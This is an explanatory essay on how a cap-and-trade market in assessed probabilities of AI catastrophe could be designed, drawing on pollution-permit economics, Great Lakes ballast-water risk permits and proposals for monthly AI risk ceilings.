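# Tradable permits for catastrophic AI risk: how a market in units of catastrophe probability could be designed

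## What a market in catastrophe probability would be

Under cap-and-trade, a government limits pollution by fixing the total amount that a group of firms may emit, issuing permits that add up to that total, and letting the firms buy and sell them. The United States has used this method for sulphur dioxide, and the European Union and California use it for greenhouse gases. A market in catastrophe probability would apply it to the chance that an AI system causes a disaster, such as an attack with a pathogen that a model helped to design, or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A regulator would decide how much of that chance all developers together may create in a year, divide that amount into small units, and let the developers trade them.

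No country has a market in catastrophe probability, but the design problems are fairly concrete. Pollution regulators have already faced many of them, and several people have proposed ways to ration AI development that resemble such a market.

### Where the idea comes from

By the 1960s, economists' standard answer to pollution was Arthur Pigou's proposal to tax each unit at the value of the damage it does. Legislators mostly ignored it and imposed fixed standards on polluters. Berta (2020), in *Efficiency without Optimality*, traces the idea of capping total pollution to economists' unhappiness with both approaches. Standards wasted money, since a tonne that one plant could remove cheaply might cost another far more. The tax required a money figure for the damage done by one more tonne of pollution, which nobody had. In 1968 John Dales, a Toronto economist working on pollution in the Great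 Lakes, suggested that politicians should set the total and a market should settle who cuts. He wrote that economists "cannot be of any significant help" in setting the total.

Trading lowers the total cost of meeting a cap on emissions. Suppose a permit to emit one tonne sells for $100. A plant that can remove its next tonne for $60 will do so and sell a permit to a plant that would have to spend $150. Trading continues until the last tonne removed costs the same at every plant, at which point no other division of the cuts would lower the total cost. *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (Montgomery, 1972) proves this for permits and also shows that the permits end up with the same firms regardless of who receives them first. *The Tradable-Permits Approach to Protecting the Commons* (Tietenberg, 2003) explains that a permit's value to a firm depends on what the firm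 would otherwise spend on cutting emissions, which a gift of permits doesn't change. A government can therefore decide on political grounds whether to auction permits or give them away, without raising the total cost of meeting the cap. These results assume a competitive market.

### A unit that nobody can meter

A market in catastrophe probability would trade units of risk instead of tonnes of emissions. One risk unit would be a one-in-100,000 assessed probability of a defined catastrophe within one year, and a permit would allow its holder to impose one risk unit in a stated year. The regulator would cap total risk by issuing a fixed number of permits. Each developer would have to surrender permits to the regulator to cover the risk it imposes.

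The permits would be based on an assessed probability, assigned by an official or accredited assessor, because no instrument can measure the probability of catastrophe. In the sulphur market, by contrast, American law required every utility to install a gas monitor in its chimney, and Tietenberg reports that the monitors, together with stiff penalties, produced full compliance. An assessed probability may differ from the true risk and from what the developer privately believes. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing AI development in the United States, suggested taking a weighted average of several outside assessors' estimates, and conceded that such estimates are subjective.

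Experience will also be slow to correct a bad estimate. Suppose the assessors put the total for all developers at 300 units, or 0.3% a year, when the truth is 3,000 units. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 74%, compared with 97% if the assessors were right, so a tenfold error would probably go unexposed for a decade. A catastrophe may also destroy the developer that should pay the penalty and the court that should impose it, and could conceivably kill everyone. A sulphur regulator can fine a plant after a violation and take away some of next year's permits. For the worst catastrophes, enforcement afterwards may be impossible, so the whole scheme has to rely on estimates made beforehand.

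Probabilities have another inconvenience, which is that they don't quite add. If three developers each impose a 10% chance of catastrophe, independently of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 27.1%, because the simple sum of 30% counts the overlaps more than once. Hazards do add. The hazard is the rate at which catastrophe would strike, given that it has not struck yet. For a probability *p* over one year, the hazard summed over that year is

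h = −ln(1 − p)

and if H is the sum of such hazards, across developers or across years, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − exp(−H).

A 10% probability corresponds to a hazard of 0.105. Three such hazards add up to 0.316, which the second formula converts back to a probability of 27.1%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, uses the same arithmetic over time. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, or a probability of about 11%, and a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39.

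The correction hardly matters for a few hundred risk units. If three developers have 50, 125 and 125 units and their risks are independent, their combined probability is 299.7 units, while plain addition gives 300. A market could therefore treat probabilities as additive with almost no error, but not if each unit stood for several per cent.

Assuming that developers' failures are independent is a stronger assumption than the rounding. If developers share a flaw, such as a training method they all copied, their failures will tend to coincide, and the sum will overstate the chance of at least one catastrophe. That error is on the safe side. It is more dangerous to miss harm that arises when two companies' systems interact, and an assessor who studies one company at a time may leave it out of both companies' totals.

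Trading also assumes that units are interchangeable. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends the economics of regulation to tradable permits and finds that fixed limits for each source can do better than tradable ones when the things traded are not perfect substitutes. One developer's units might measure the probability of a pandemic and another's the probability of a week without electricity. Trading these one for one would keep the total number of units constant but change the risk to the public, so the catastrophe has to be defined narrowly enough to make the units alike.

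The risk allowed under an annual ceiling also accumulates. A ceiling of 0.3% a year, renewed for thirty years, allows a total probability of about 8.6%. Gan similarly notes that monthly ceilings limit the eventual probability only loosely, and that a budget for hazard accumulated over the whole period would limit it directly.

A permit could be a share of a risk ceiling, an allowance of compute (the processing power used to train and run models), or a right to release one model. The choice is largely a trade-off between how easily a regulator can check the unit and how closely it tracks the risk the regulator cares about. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, argues for compute because cloud providers already log and bill it by the hour, but admits that "compute is not harm". The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) makes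 a similar comparison among thresholds for biological threats, noting that a model's capabilities are easier to measure than the risk it poses and track that risk better than compute does, but are still an indirect measure of it. A share of a risk ceiling is the natural form to start with because its unit is the risk people fear.

### Three developers and a ceiling of 300 units

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each start with an assessed risk of 200 units, for a total of 600, and the regulator sets the ceiling at 300, or 0.3% a year. All figures in this example are invented.

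To get there they must abate, meaning take any costly step that lowers assessed risk, such as stronger safeguards, a delay or a smaller release. The cost of removing a unit starts near zero and rises with each unit cut. For A, it rises by $0.1 million per unit, so the hundredth unit costs about $10 million. For B and C, it rises by $0.2 million per unit, so the hundredth costs about $20 million. The total cost of a cut is the area under this rising line, which is half the slope times the square of the number of units cut.

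If the regulator orders each developer to remove 100 units, A spends $500 million and B and C spend $1 billion each, for a total of $2.5 billion. This is wasteful because B and C each pay $20 million to remove their last unit, when A could remove another for $10 million.

With tradable permits, each developer cuts until its next unit would cost more than a permit. At a price of *p* million dollars, A cuts 10*p* units and B and C cut 5*p* each, which makes 20*p* in all. The ceiling requires 300 units of cuts, so the price settles at $15 million.

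| Developer | Equal cuts | Cost | Cuts with trading | Cost | Risk left with trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $500m | 150 | $1,125m | 50 |
| B | 100 | $1,000m | 75 | $562.5m | 125 |
| C | 100 | $1,000m | 75 | $562.5m | 125 |
| Total | 300 | $2,500m | 300 | $2,250m | 300 |

Meeting the same ceiling now costs $2.25 billion, a tenth less. Suppose the regulator had given each developer 100 permits. A needs only 50, sells the other 50 for $750 million, and ends up $125 million better off than under equal cuts. B and C each buy 25 permits for $375 million and still save $62.5 million each after paying for them. If the regulator had given all 300 permits to B, the final risks would still be 50, 125 and 125, and only the payments would differ.

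That last claim may not hold with only three traders. When each developer starts with 100 permits, A is the only seller, and a sole seller can hold permits back to push up the price. Few firms work on frontier AI, the development of the most capable models, so Montgomery's competitive market describes it less well than it describes several hundred power stations.

### A tax would do the same job, and perhaps do it better

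The regulator in the example could have charged each developer $15 million per unit of assessed risk instead of issuing permits, and the developers would have made the same cuts. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys similar taxes, for harms that include systemic risk from rapid frontier development, and lists measurement among the difficulties. A tax on assessed risk needs the same assessors as a cap, so the difficulty of measuring risk is no reason to prefer one over the other.

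A difference appears once the regulator is unsure what abatement costs. Under a cap the amount of risk is fixed and the price moves. Under a tax the price is fixed and the amount of risk moves. In 1974 Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which kind of mistake is cheaper. Let B″ be the slope of the marginal benefit of abatement (usually negative, as further cuts bring less and less), C″ the slope of its marginal cost, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. For small errors, the expected advantage of the price over the quantity is

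Δ = σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″) = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

The sign of Δ depends only on B″ + C″. If the benefit of further cuts falls more steeply around the target than their cost rises, Δ is negative and the regulator should fix the quantity. If the benefit is nearly the same for every unit, Δ is positive and the regulator should fix the price.

This is awkward for a cap on probability, because the expected harm from a catastrophe is its probability times the loss. Going from 300 units to 299 lowers expected harm by the same amount as going from 600 to 599. So B″ is zero, and Δ is σ²/(2C″), which is always positive. Weitzman wrote that in this situation it would be "foolish to name quantities".

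In the example, a cap does $90 million worse than a tax whether abatement costs more or less than the regulator planned. Suppose each risk unit does $15 million of expected harm, and abatement is equally likely to cost $3 million a unit more than planned or $3 million less. If it costs more, the cap still forces 300 cuts and the permit price rises to $18 million, whereas developers facing a $15 million tax would have stopped at 240. The extra 60 cuts each cost between $15 million and $18 million and prevent $15 million of harm, which wastes $90 million. If abatement costs less, the cap stops at 300 cuts when another 60 would have been worth making, which also loses $90 million. The formula gives the same result, since σ² is 9, the three developers' combined marginal cost rises by $0.05 million a unit, and 9 divided by twice 0.05 is 90.

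The danger of crossing a catastrophic threshold is a reason to limit quantity rather than set a price, but that reason weakens when nobody knows where the threshold lies. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, ran a climate-economy model in which damage rises steeply beyond three degrees of warming. A known threshold strengthened the case for a quantity limit. With an unknown threshold, expected damage rose smoothly, because each increment of warming added only a little to the chance of having crossed it. An assessed probability of catastrophe already averages over this kind of uncertainty. There may well be a capability level at which AI becomes uncontrollable, and the risk units measure the assessor's uncertainty about where it lies. Pizer also found that the choice between a cap and a tax matters much less than acting at all. Even with a known threshold, the best cap never beat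 the best tax by more than 10% of the gain from acting.

### Why people want a cap anyway

Setting the tax rate requires putting a value on the loss. The $15 million in the example implies that the catastrophe would cost $1.5 trillion, since there are 100,000 units in a certainty. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones, uses the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life to estimate that a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. One risk unit is a thousandth of that risk, so a person should be willing to pay $100 to avoid it. If the catastrophe kills everyone, and one counts only the 340 million or so people in the United States, the right tax is about $34 billion a unit. Removing a unit, even the last, would never cost developers B and C more than $40 million, so a tax that high would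 in effect ban them from imposing any risk. If the catastrophe means 150,000 deaths, the same method gives $15 million. The rate therefore varies by a factor of more than two thousand depending on how the catastrophe is defined. The $34 billion figure also assumes that the end of humanity is no worse than the sum of the individual deaths, which is open to question.

Weitzman's *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* (2009) is similarly pessimistic about valuing the losses from very high temperatures. Decades earlier, Dales had concluded that if the damage has no price, a legislature should choose the quantity of pollution. This is a good reason to give up on the ideal tax, but a weaker reason to prefer a cap. William Baumol and Wallace Oates, who shared Dales's doubts about valuing damage, proposed in 1971 to choose the quantity politically and then adjust a tax until polluters met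 it. Berta treats the two schemes as nearly the same, but for catastrophic risk they differ because the right tax takes time to find. A few years of excess pollution in a river may be tolerable while officials adjust the tax. With AI, each year of too low a tax is a year of assessed risk above the limit, and the harm, if it comes, may not be reversible. Weitzman's paper also describes the small probability of disaster as not objectively knowable, and a cap on assessed probability still has that problem, although it avoids having to value the loss.

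The cap also has a political attraction that Weitzman's formula leaves out. Citizens can read a ceiling of 0.3% a year and object to it, whereas a tax of $15 million a unit does not show them how much danger the country has accepted, because that depends on what developers find profitable. Aviation regulators already publish tolerances. The AI Futures Project cites the American limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight-hours and compares it with its own illustrative ceiling for AI, a 1% existential risk per company per month, which it calls enormously high. But AI has no agreed tolerance yet to write into law. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which put 98 statements to 166 experts in late 2024, found broad agreement that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but describes which thresholds would be appropriate as still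 unclear.

Another reason to prefer a cap is distrust of whoever sets the tax rate, along with doubt about what the rate will achieve. Weitzman noted in a footnote that if an executive agency sets prices while the legislature sets quantities, the price may be more exposed to special interests. Under a cap, the lobbying would shift to extra permits and more lenient risk assessments, and there is no obvious reason to expect less of it. The doubt about effects is better founded. Suppose the example's regulator sets the tax at $15 million per unit and abatement costs rise twice as fast as expected. Developers would then cut 150 units instead of 300, leaving 450. A cap would have kept the total at 300, with a permit price of $30 million, unless the law included a price ceiling, as California's carbon market does.

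Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, drops the assumption that the regulator can put probabilities on abatement costs and judges each policy by its worst case. By that test, permits beat taxes when the regulator knows little enough about the slope of costs. But Hill assumes that damage accelerates with emissions. Expected harm from AI catastrophe does not accelerate with probability, so the result does not carry over as it stands.

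*Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang 2026) covers the linear case directly. In Kang's model, the regulator knows the average benefit of a unit of abatement and the likely range of costs, but not how the two vary together. The regulator may use any schedule of payments, but to guard against the worst case should fix a quantity, which Kang interprets as a cap with tradable permits. Firms facing a tax abate least when abatement is expensive, and in the worst case that is also when it is most valuable, so only the abatement that is certain to happen counts. If abatement instead tends to be cheap when it is valuable, a flat price is best.

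Whether the correlation is positive or negative for AI is a factual question, and even a small correlation is enough to matter. In the earlier example of the expensive and cheap years, the tax's $90 million advantage disappears if a risk unit does $1.5 million more expected harm than average in the expensive year and $1.5 million less in the cheap one. Any larger difference favours the cap. Such a link is easy to imagine, though nobody has measured it. When models are improving quickly, delay costs a developer more in lost sales, and assessors are also more likely to be underrating the danger, so each assessed unit represents more true risk.

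Kang's argument is the best formal case for capping a quantity whose harm is linear, but its condition for setting the cap is hard to reconcile with the older case for one. The regulator should set the cap where the expected cost of removing the last unit equals its average benefit. This requires knowing the money value of a risk unit, the figure that ranged from $15 million to $34 billion.

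## Great Lakes shipping: permits for the chance of an invasion

Economists have already designed a market in probabilities, to limit the risk of cargo ships bringing invasive species into the Great Lakes. Ships carry ballast water to stay stable, and they can release living organisms when they pump it out in port. Michigan officials predicted in 1996 that one invader of the lakes, the zebra mussel, would cost $5 billion over a decade. *Tradeable risk permits to prevent future introductions of invasive alien species* (Horan and Lupi, 2005) proposed that every ocean-going ship entering the lakes should hold permits for the probability that it starts an invasion. A regulator would set the acceptable total, and shipowners would trade permits with each other.

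### Rating a ship

*Economic Incentives for Controlling Trade-Related Biological Invasions in the Great Lakes*, Horan and Lupi's companion paper about subsidies, explains why a regulator can't charge ships for the organisms they release. Most ships never release a species that takes hold, though any of them might, and when a new shrimp turns up in the lakes, nobody can tell which ship brought it. The regulator therefore has to charge for each ship's estimated risk, based on things an inspector can see. Officials who run trading schemes for farm runoff similarly estimate a farm's pollution from how the farmer manages the land.

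The estimate starts with the ship's size. A bigger ship holds more ballast, and the model makes the chance of carrying a species into the lakes proportional to ballast capacity. The ship's equipment then reduces that chance. For one ship and one species, the yearly probability of an invasion is

q = βk(1 − φ_B)(1 − φ_H)(1 − φ_F)

where k is the chance that the untreated ship brings the species in, and β is the chance that the species then establishes itself, which Horan and Lupi put at 10%. The three φ terms are the fractions of organisms that the ship removes by exchanging its ballast in mid-ocean, heating it and filtering it.

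Horan and Lupi applied this to 315 ships and to three species from the Black and Caspian Sea region: a small crustacean called *Corophium*, a group of shrimps called mysids, and a small fish. They assumed that each species had a 10% chance of invading in any year if no ship took precautions. Spread over the ships, that comes to about 33 risk units for an average ship. A fine filter, which stops 95% of *Corophium*, would leave the ship with fewer than 2 units. Heating the ballast to 40°C would leave about 3, and exchanging three quarters of it at sea would leave about 8.

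The probability that at least one ship starts an invasion is

P = 1 − Π(1 − qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the probability for ship i and Π means multiplying the terms for all the ships together. Each term is the chance that one ship does not start an invasion, so the product is the chance that none does. The formula counts only the first invasion by each species. Horan and Lupi knew of no Great Lakes invader that anyone had ever eradicated, so a second arrival of the same species does little further harm.

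The 10% starting figure is a judgement. Horan and Lupi chose it because it implies a 65% chance of an invasion over a decade, which fitted biologists' view that these invasions were somewhat likely. The model therefore compares ships' risks, but the overall level is an assumption. If that level is wrong, trades can still go to the right ships, but total risk may exceed the ceiling. Precautions that halve every ship's risk bring the total down to about 5% if it started at 10%, but only to about 11% if it started at 20%. AI assessors could likewise be fairly confident that one developer is twice as dangerous as another but have little idea whether the total is 300 units or 3,000.

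Even the comparison between ships is rough. Horan and Lupi lacked data on individual ports, so their model gives a ship the same rating per tonne of ballast wherever it has been, and they call their results a numerical example. Ratings of the species themselves also vary. According to an abstract for the Society for Freshwater Science (2026) annual meeting, governments around the lakes built their own tools for predicting which species will become invasive, and different tools can give the same species very different ratings. In a permit market, the choice of tool would therefore affect how many permits someone owes.

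In a 2013 thesis on economic instruments against invasive species, Baroni nonetheless considers ballast water one of the more promising cases, because some data exist on how well the treatments work. Horticulture and fish farming lack such data, and Baroni concludes that permits cannot work where nobody can estimate the probabilities. AI is closer to horticulture, because developers can test whether a safeguard blocks a dangerous request but nobody has measured how much it reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

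### What trading would save

In the ideal version of the scheme, each species would have its own permits and each ship would have its own price. Horan and Lupi thought this too cumbersome to run, according to Baroni, and studied a simpler market with one kind of permit, covering the chance of introducing any species and traded one for one. This market always cost less than requiring every ship to use the same technology. The savings were largest when the regulator allowed an intermediate amount of risk. Under strict limits the savings were small, and trading costs might cancel them.

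The companion paper models a subsidy that pays shipowners the same rate for every unit of risk a ship removes, which gives them the same incentive to cut risk as a permit price at that level. The table compares yearly costs under this subsidy with those under the cheapest possible way of meeting each limit and under subsidies for a single technology. Costs are indexed so that the cheapest way of meeting the 5% limit equals 100.

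| Yearly limit for each species | Cheapest possible | One price for risk | Filters only | Ballast exchange only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 128 | 155.6 | 210.3 |
| 1% | 202.5 | 220.5 | 234.2 | 359 |
| 0.5% | 221.1 | 235.4 | 246.3 | 387.6 |

At the 5% limit, paying for filters alone costs 22% more than paying for reductions in risk. At the 0.5% limit, the difference is about 5%, because most ships need a filter under either scheme.

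The same thing happens with the three AI developers. At a ceiling of 300 units, trading was 10% cheaper than equal cuts. At a ceiling of 30, A would remove all 200 of its units and B and C would remove 185 each, which is only 2% cheaper than ordering each to remove 190. A government that wanted almost no risk could therefore require the same safeguards of everyone at little extra cost, provided it chose the right safeguards. For the ships, for example, a subsidy for heating cost more than ten times the minimum at the 5% limit and could not reach 0.5% at any price.

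American regulators chose uniform rules. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Vessel General Permits* describes the 2013 federal permit for ships, which set numeric limits on ballast discharges for the first time. Two industry bodies, the European Sea Ports Organisation and the World Shipping Council, told Baroni that market instruments were the wrong solution for ballast water. Even with a uniform limit, regulators need to estimate probabilities, because they can't tell how much risk the limit allows without knowing how the concentration of organisms in ballast relates to the chance that a species establishes itself. The National Research Council wrote a report to help the American regulators understand this relationship.

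### A unit that adds up

In the ideal scheme, each ship would need its own price because an extra unit of risk from one ship matters only if no other ship starts the invasion, and the chance of that differs slightly from ship to ship. Horan and Lupi suggest that ignoring these differences may be the main reason using a single price costs 28% more than the cheapest solution at the 5% limit.

The paper's formula implies that the effect is tiny. An average ship's probability is about 0.03%, so moving a unit of risk from that ship to one three times as dangerous changes the unit's effect on the total by less than 0.1%. Much of the extra cost probably comes from covering three species with one permit. Under the single price, ships cut the risk from the mysids and the fish further below their limits than the cheapest solution did, while the risk from *Corophium* was exactly at its limit. AI law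 could have the same problem if a legislature set separate ceilings for engineered pandemics and for attacks on power grids. A single permit covering both would make developers pay for cuts that neither ceiling required.

Individual prices are unnecessary. Feng and Hennessy (2008) replied in *Least-cost tradeable risk permit scheme for controlling risk* that the traded unit should be linear in the logarithm of each ship's probability of *not* causing an invasion. If ships are independent, these probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add. The negative of this logarithm is the hazard from the previous section, so the ships' hazards trade exactly one for one.

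The choice between probabilities and hazards hardly matters for AI developers with 50, 125 and 125 units, where plain addition was off by only 0.3 units. It would affect trades if the risks were much larger. Suppose one developer had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and another had a 30% chance. An extra percentage point of risk would raise the total by 0.7 points if it came from the safer developer, and by 0.9 points if it came from the more dangerous one.

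### A flaw that two developers share

This arithmetic requires the risks to be independent. Horan and Lupi have a decent argument that they are for ships. Organisms released by two ships could help each other only if they met, which is unlikely because they are few and microscopic and the lake is enormous. AI developers are much less isolated. They hire each other's staff, read the same papers and train on much of the same text, so a weakness in one company's model may well exist in another's.

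Suppose A, B and C hold 100 permits each, and the assessors have rated each of them correctly. A and B share a flaw, so anything that would make A's system cause a catastrophe would make B's do so too. Together they impose 100 units of risk, not 200. C's risk is independent and adds another 100, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 200 units, ignoring the small chance that C's system and the other two all cause one.

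A now improves its safeguards, cuts its risk to 50 units and sells 50 permits to C, which uses them to release something more dangerous. The first two rows of the table show the result, and the other rows show different trades from the same starting point.

| | A | B | C | Permits in use | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trading | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| A sells 50 to C | 50 | 100 | 150 | 300 | 250 |
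| A and B each sell 50 to C | 50 | 50 | 200 | 300 | 250 |
| C sells 25 each to A and B | 125 | 125 | 50 | 300 | 175 |

Everyone has complied and the permits still total 300, but the true risk has risen by a quarter. A's new safeguards did not reduce the public's risk, because B's system still fails in every situation where A's no longer would, and C's extra 50 units add to it. On the invented cost figures from the previous section, A spends $625 million on its cuts and C saves $750 million, so together they save $125 million. The added 50 units of risk cause $750 million of expected harm, at $15 million each.

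The true risk is still below the ceiling, because a shared flaw makes the permits add up to more than the true risk. It can make trades wasteful or harmful, but it cannot raise the true risk above 300 if the assessors rate each developer correctly.

How much this matters depends on what the law counts. If the catastrophe is an attack that kills 150,000 people, it can happen twice, and a flaw that makes A's and B's systems fail together may cause two attacks. The *expected number* of catastrophes is then the sum of the probabilities, regardless of correlation. That sum is 0.003 a year both before and after A's sale, so one-for-one trading is correct. If the catastrophe is human extinction, it can happen only once, like the invasion of a lake by a species that nobody can remove, and the table applies.

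### When one system makes another more dangerous

Interactions between systems are a worse problem because they can push the total risk above the ceiling. Horan and Lupi admit that treating ships as independent is a simplification for species that need many arrivals to establish themselves. Two ships might each release too few animals to start a population but together release enough.

The same problem could arise in AI through theft. Suppose A releases a model that is very good at finding security holes in software, and C's safety depends on keeping its own model away from criminals. When A, B and C are assessed separately, each imposes 100 units of risk. But criminals can use A's model to help steal C's, which adds another 60 units, so the permits cover only 300 of the 360 units of true risk.

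It isn't obvious who should hold permits for the extra 60 units, since withdrawing either model would remove all 60. If A and C must each cover the full amount, they surrender 120 permits for 60 units of risk. If each covers half, the total is right, but each saves only 30 permits by taking a step that removes 60 units, so it may not take that step. Requiring the second developer to cover all 60 gets the total right and gives that developer the right incentive, but it also rewards companies for rushing to be first.

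The assessors would have to find the interaction before dividing the bill. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that current methods cannot handle the number of variables involved in AI risk or the interactions between them. Simpler models often treat linked variables as independent. Bayesian networks, which set out how each event changes the probability of others, can represent the links, but they become hard to compute as they grow, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities for them. To assess interactions between developers, assessors would also need confidential information from several competing companies.

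### Trading ratios and limits on holdings

Air pollution regulators have faced a milder form of this problem. Atkinson and Tietenberg (1982) pointed out that total emissions don't determine how clean the air is in a particular place. To protect the most polluted spot with an ordinary emissions market, the regulator has to lower the total for everyone, so distant plants cut more than they need to. An AI regulator could similarly issue 240 permits instead of 300, leaving 60 units of room for interactions. This is simple, but careful developers would pay more for permits because of other developers' interactions, and the regulator would still have to estimate roughly how much room to leave.

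A more precise remedy is a trading ratio, the number of permits a buyer needs to replace one permit given up by a seller. Suppose half of the risk that A removes is risk that B would still impose. Two units of A's cuts then make room for only one new unit from C, so C must buy two permits for each unit it adds. If a share *s* of the seller's cuts overlaps with someone else's risk, and the buyer's risk is independent, the ratio is 1/(1 − *s*). At 90% overlap, the ratio is ten. In the example, the overlap is complete, so no ratio is high enough and the regulator would have to block the sale.

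The right ratio also changes as developers trade. At the start, A and B can lower the true risk only if both make cuts. If each gives up 50 permits and C receives only 50 of the 100, the true risk stays at 200, so the ratio is two. If A has already cut to 50 by itself, B's next 50 units of cuts lower the true risk by 50, so the ratio for B's permits is one. A fixed schedule of ratios for each pair of companies would soon be wrong.

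Existing water pollution programmes use trading ratios mainly to deal with uncertainty. A sewage plant's discharge is fairly predictable, while runoff from farms depends on the weather. Horan and Shortle, in *Endogenous risk and point-nonpoint uncertainty trading ratios*, report that official guidance recommends large ratios that penalise cuts in runoff, and that all existing programmes follow it. They dispute the guidance's reasoning. Cutting an erratic source can also make very bad years less likely, which is a reason to value those cuts more. Horan, in *Point-Nonpoint Heresy?!*, offers an explanation for ratios below one.

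Economic theory gives an AI regulator little reason to copy the official guidance and demand extra permits from developers whose risk is hard to estimate. Hennessy and Feng's *When Should Uncertain Nonpoint Emissions Be Penalized in a Trading Program?* examines when an uncertain unit should cost more than a certain one, in a setting where damage accelerates as pollution rises. Expected harm from a catastrophe rises only in proportion to its probability, so a developer whose risk is estimated at 50 to 150 units, with an average of 100, should need the same number of permits as one whose risk is known to be 100. A surcharge might still encourage developers to provide better evidence.

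Good ratios also depend on what it costs each company to cut, though the usual attraction of permits is that the regulator need not know this. Holland and Yates show that when companies know their costs and the regulator doesn't, ratios based only on the damage from each source are generally not the best ones. In their examples, a global carbon market and a regional nitrogen market, the gains from better ratios ranged from substantial to trivial. For AI, not knowing the costs is probably a smaller problem than estimating the overlap between every pair of developers, which the regulator would have to do first.

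Limits on correlated holdings need less information. The regulator would cap the total permits held by a group of similar developers, such as those that build on the same underlying model or rely on the same safety technique, and would only have to know who belongs to the group. Such a cap suits interactions, where A's and C's risks are worse in combination. It also makes sense if two simultaneous failures would do more than twice the harm of one, for instance because hospitals could cope with one outbreak but not two.

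Such a limit would do nothing about the shared flaw in the table. A's sale reduced the number of permits A and B held together, so no cap on their joint holdings would have stopped it. In the last row, the true risk falls when permits move towards the pair. A better rule would treat A and B as a single source for the risk they share. Together they would surrender 100 permits for the flaw, and the regulator would issue 200 in total instead of 300. A could then free permits for sale by improving its system only once B had improved its own, and the two companies would have to agree on who pays.

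If assessors understood a shared flaw well enough to measure the overlap, the regulator could often just order both developers to fix it. Ratios and group rules are more useful when assessors have not found a shared flaw but suspect one because the two systems are alike. In that case, assessors would have to guess the size of the overlap.

The small number of frontier developers weakens competition in the market, but it makes interactions easier to assess. A fleet of 315 ships has 49,455 pairs that might interact, while a group of three developers has only three. An assessor could examine every proposed trade and approve it only if the estimated combined risk of all the systems did not rise. This would slow trading, but three developers would probably not trade often.

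## A monthly risk ceiling for each AI company

In 2016 *Risk Contracts*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposed rationing the chance of destroying the world, much as the ballast-water scheme rationed the chance of losing a lake to an invasive species. It compared its contracts to carbon permits. Anyone could run an experiment that might end humanity if they first bought enough of a fixed risk budget. In 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested a monthly limit on the existential risk each AI company may create, and Gan built an economic model of such a limit, but neither lets companies trade their risk allowances.

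### Risk contracts

Under the 2016 proposal, each holder starts with a budget and subtracts the probability that each of its actions destroys the world. The example budget is 5 × 10⁻¹², or one two-millionth of a risk unit. In the discussion under the post, the proposer suggested giving each person alive a budget of 10⁻¹⁵. For about 7.5 billion people, that comes to a worldwide total of three quarters of a risk unit, which would never be renewed. By comparison, the three developers in the running example have 300 units every year.

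A holder who sells part of a budget must first give up permits to cover the chance that the buyer breaks the rules. The contract counts any breach as if it had destroyed the world. If developer A has 50 spare permits and sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that buyer C will break the contract, A must give up 10 permits and can sell only 40. At 1 in 2,000, A must give up all 50. Few companies could be that confident in a competitor, so the rule would stop most trade. It would be more reasonable to count only the amount by which C is expected to exceed its permits. A 1% chance that C exceeds them by 100 units adds one unit of risk, and an assessor who already inspects C could include that unit in C's own rating.

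The discount makes more sense when an AI builds other AIs. The post treats this as a special case because the seller can control how reliable the buyer is. Suppose each AI passes half its budget to the one it builds, and each halving of risk takes one more unit of safety work. The tenth AI in the chain then needs ten units of work, and the first ten need 55 in all. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of generations.

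One commenter doubted that anyone could measure probabilities as small as 10⁻¹². The proposer replied that upper bounds are enough, and that rocket engineers already use calculated failure rates to decide how many backup components to fit. Another commenter cited Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed although its models showed little risk. This commenter argued that people who must limit the risk in a model often take more of the risk that the model leaves out. This is a serious objection to any charge on assessed risk, because upper bounds work much less well for dangers that no assessor has thought of than for faulty components.

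Another objection was that surviving one risk renews the budget for taking the next. Someone who drives to the cinema on Friday and comes home unharmed has as much of a future on Saturday as before. This is correct for a person deciding on Saturday whether to drive again, because Friday's risk has passed. But a legislature deciding in advance how many trips to allow has to count the risk of all of them, just as it has to count the risk from every year of an annual ceiling.

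The same commenter pointed out that repeated risks compound. A round of Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver carries a one-in-six chance of death, so the chance of dying within seven rounds is 1 − (5/6)⁷, or about 72%. Simple subtraction would instead deduct 7/6 from the budget, which is impossible as a probability. The deduction would also depend on whether the player counted the rounds as seven events or one. The proposer answered that the difference is negligible for small probabilities, which is true of budgets like 10⁻¹⁵. Adding hazards instead of probabilities solves the problem for risks of any size. Each round has a hazard of −ln(5/6), or about 0.182, and seven rounds add up to 1.276, which converts back to 72% however the player groups them.

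### One per cent a month

The AI Futures Project lists four options for slowing AI development. The last, which it considers ideal if a government can carry it out well, is a rule for each company such as "less than 1% existential risk per month". That limit is large enough for compounding to matter. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from a company's operations over a stated future period. Their estimates would be averaged using the same weights for every company, so a regulator could not favour one company by relying on the most lenient assessor.

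The 1% monthly ceiling comes from a worked example. In it, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. Regulation cuts that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries a 1% risk and the risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%, which is close to the 40% target.

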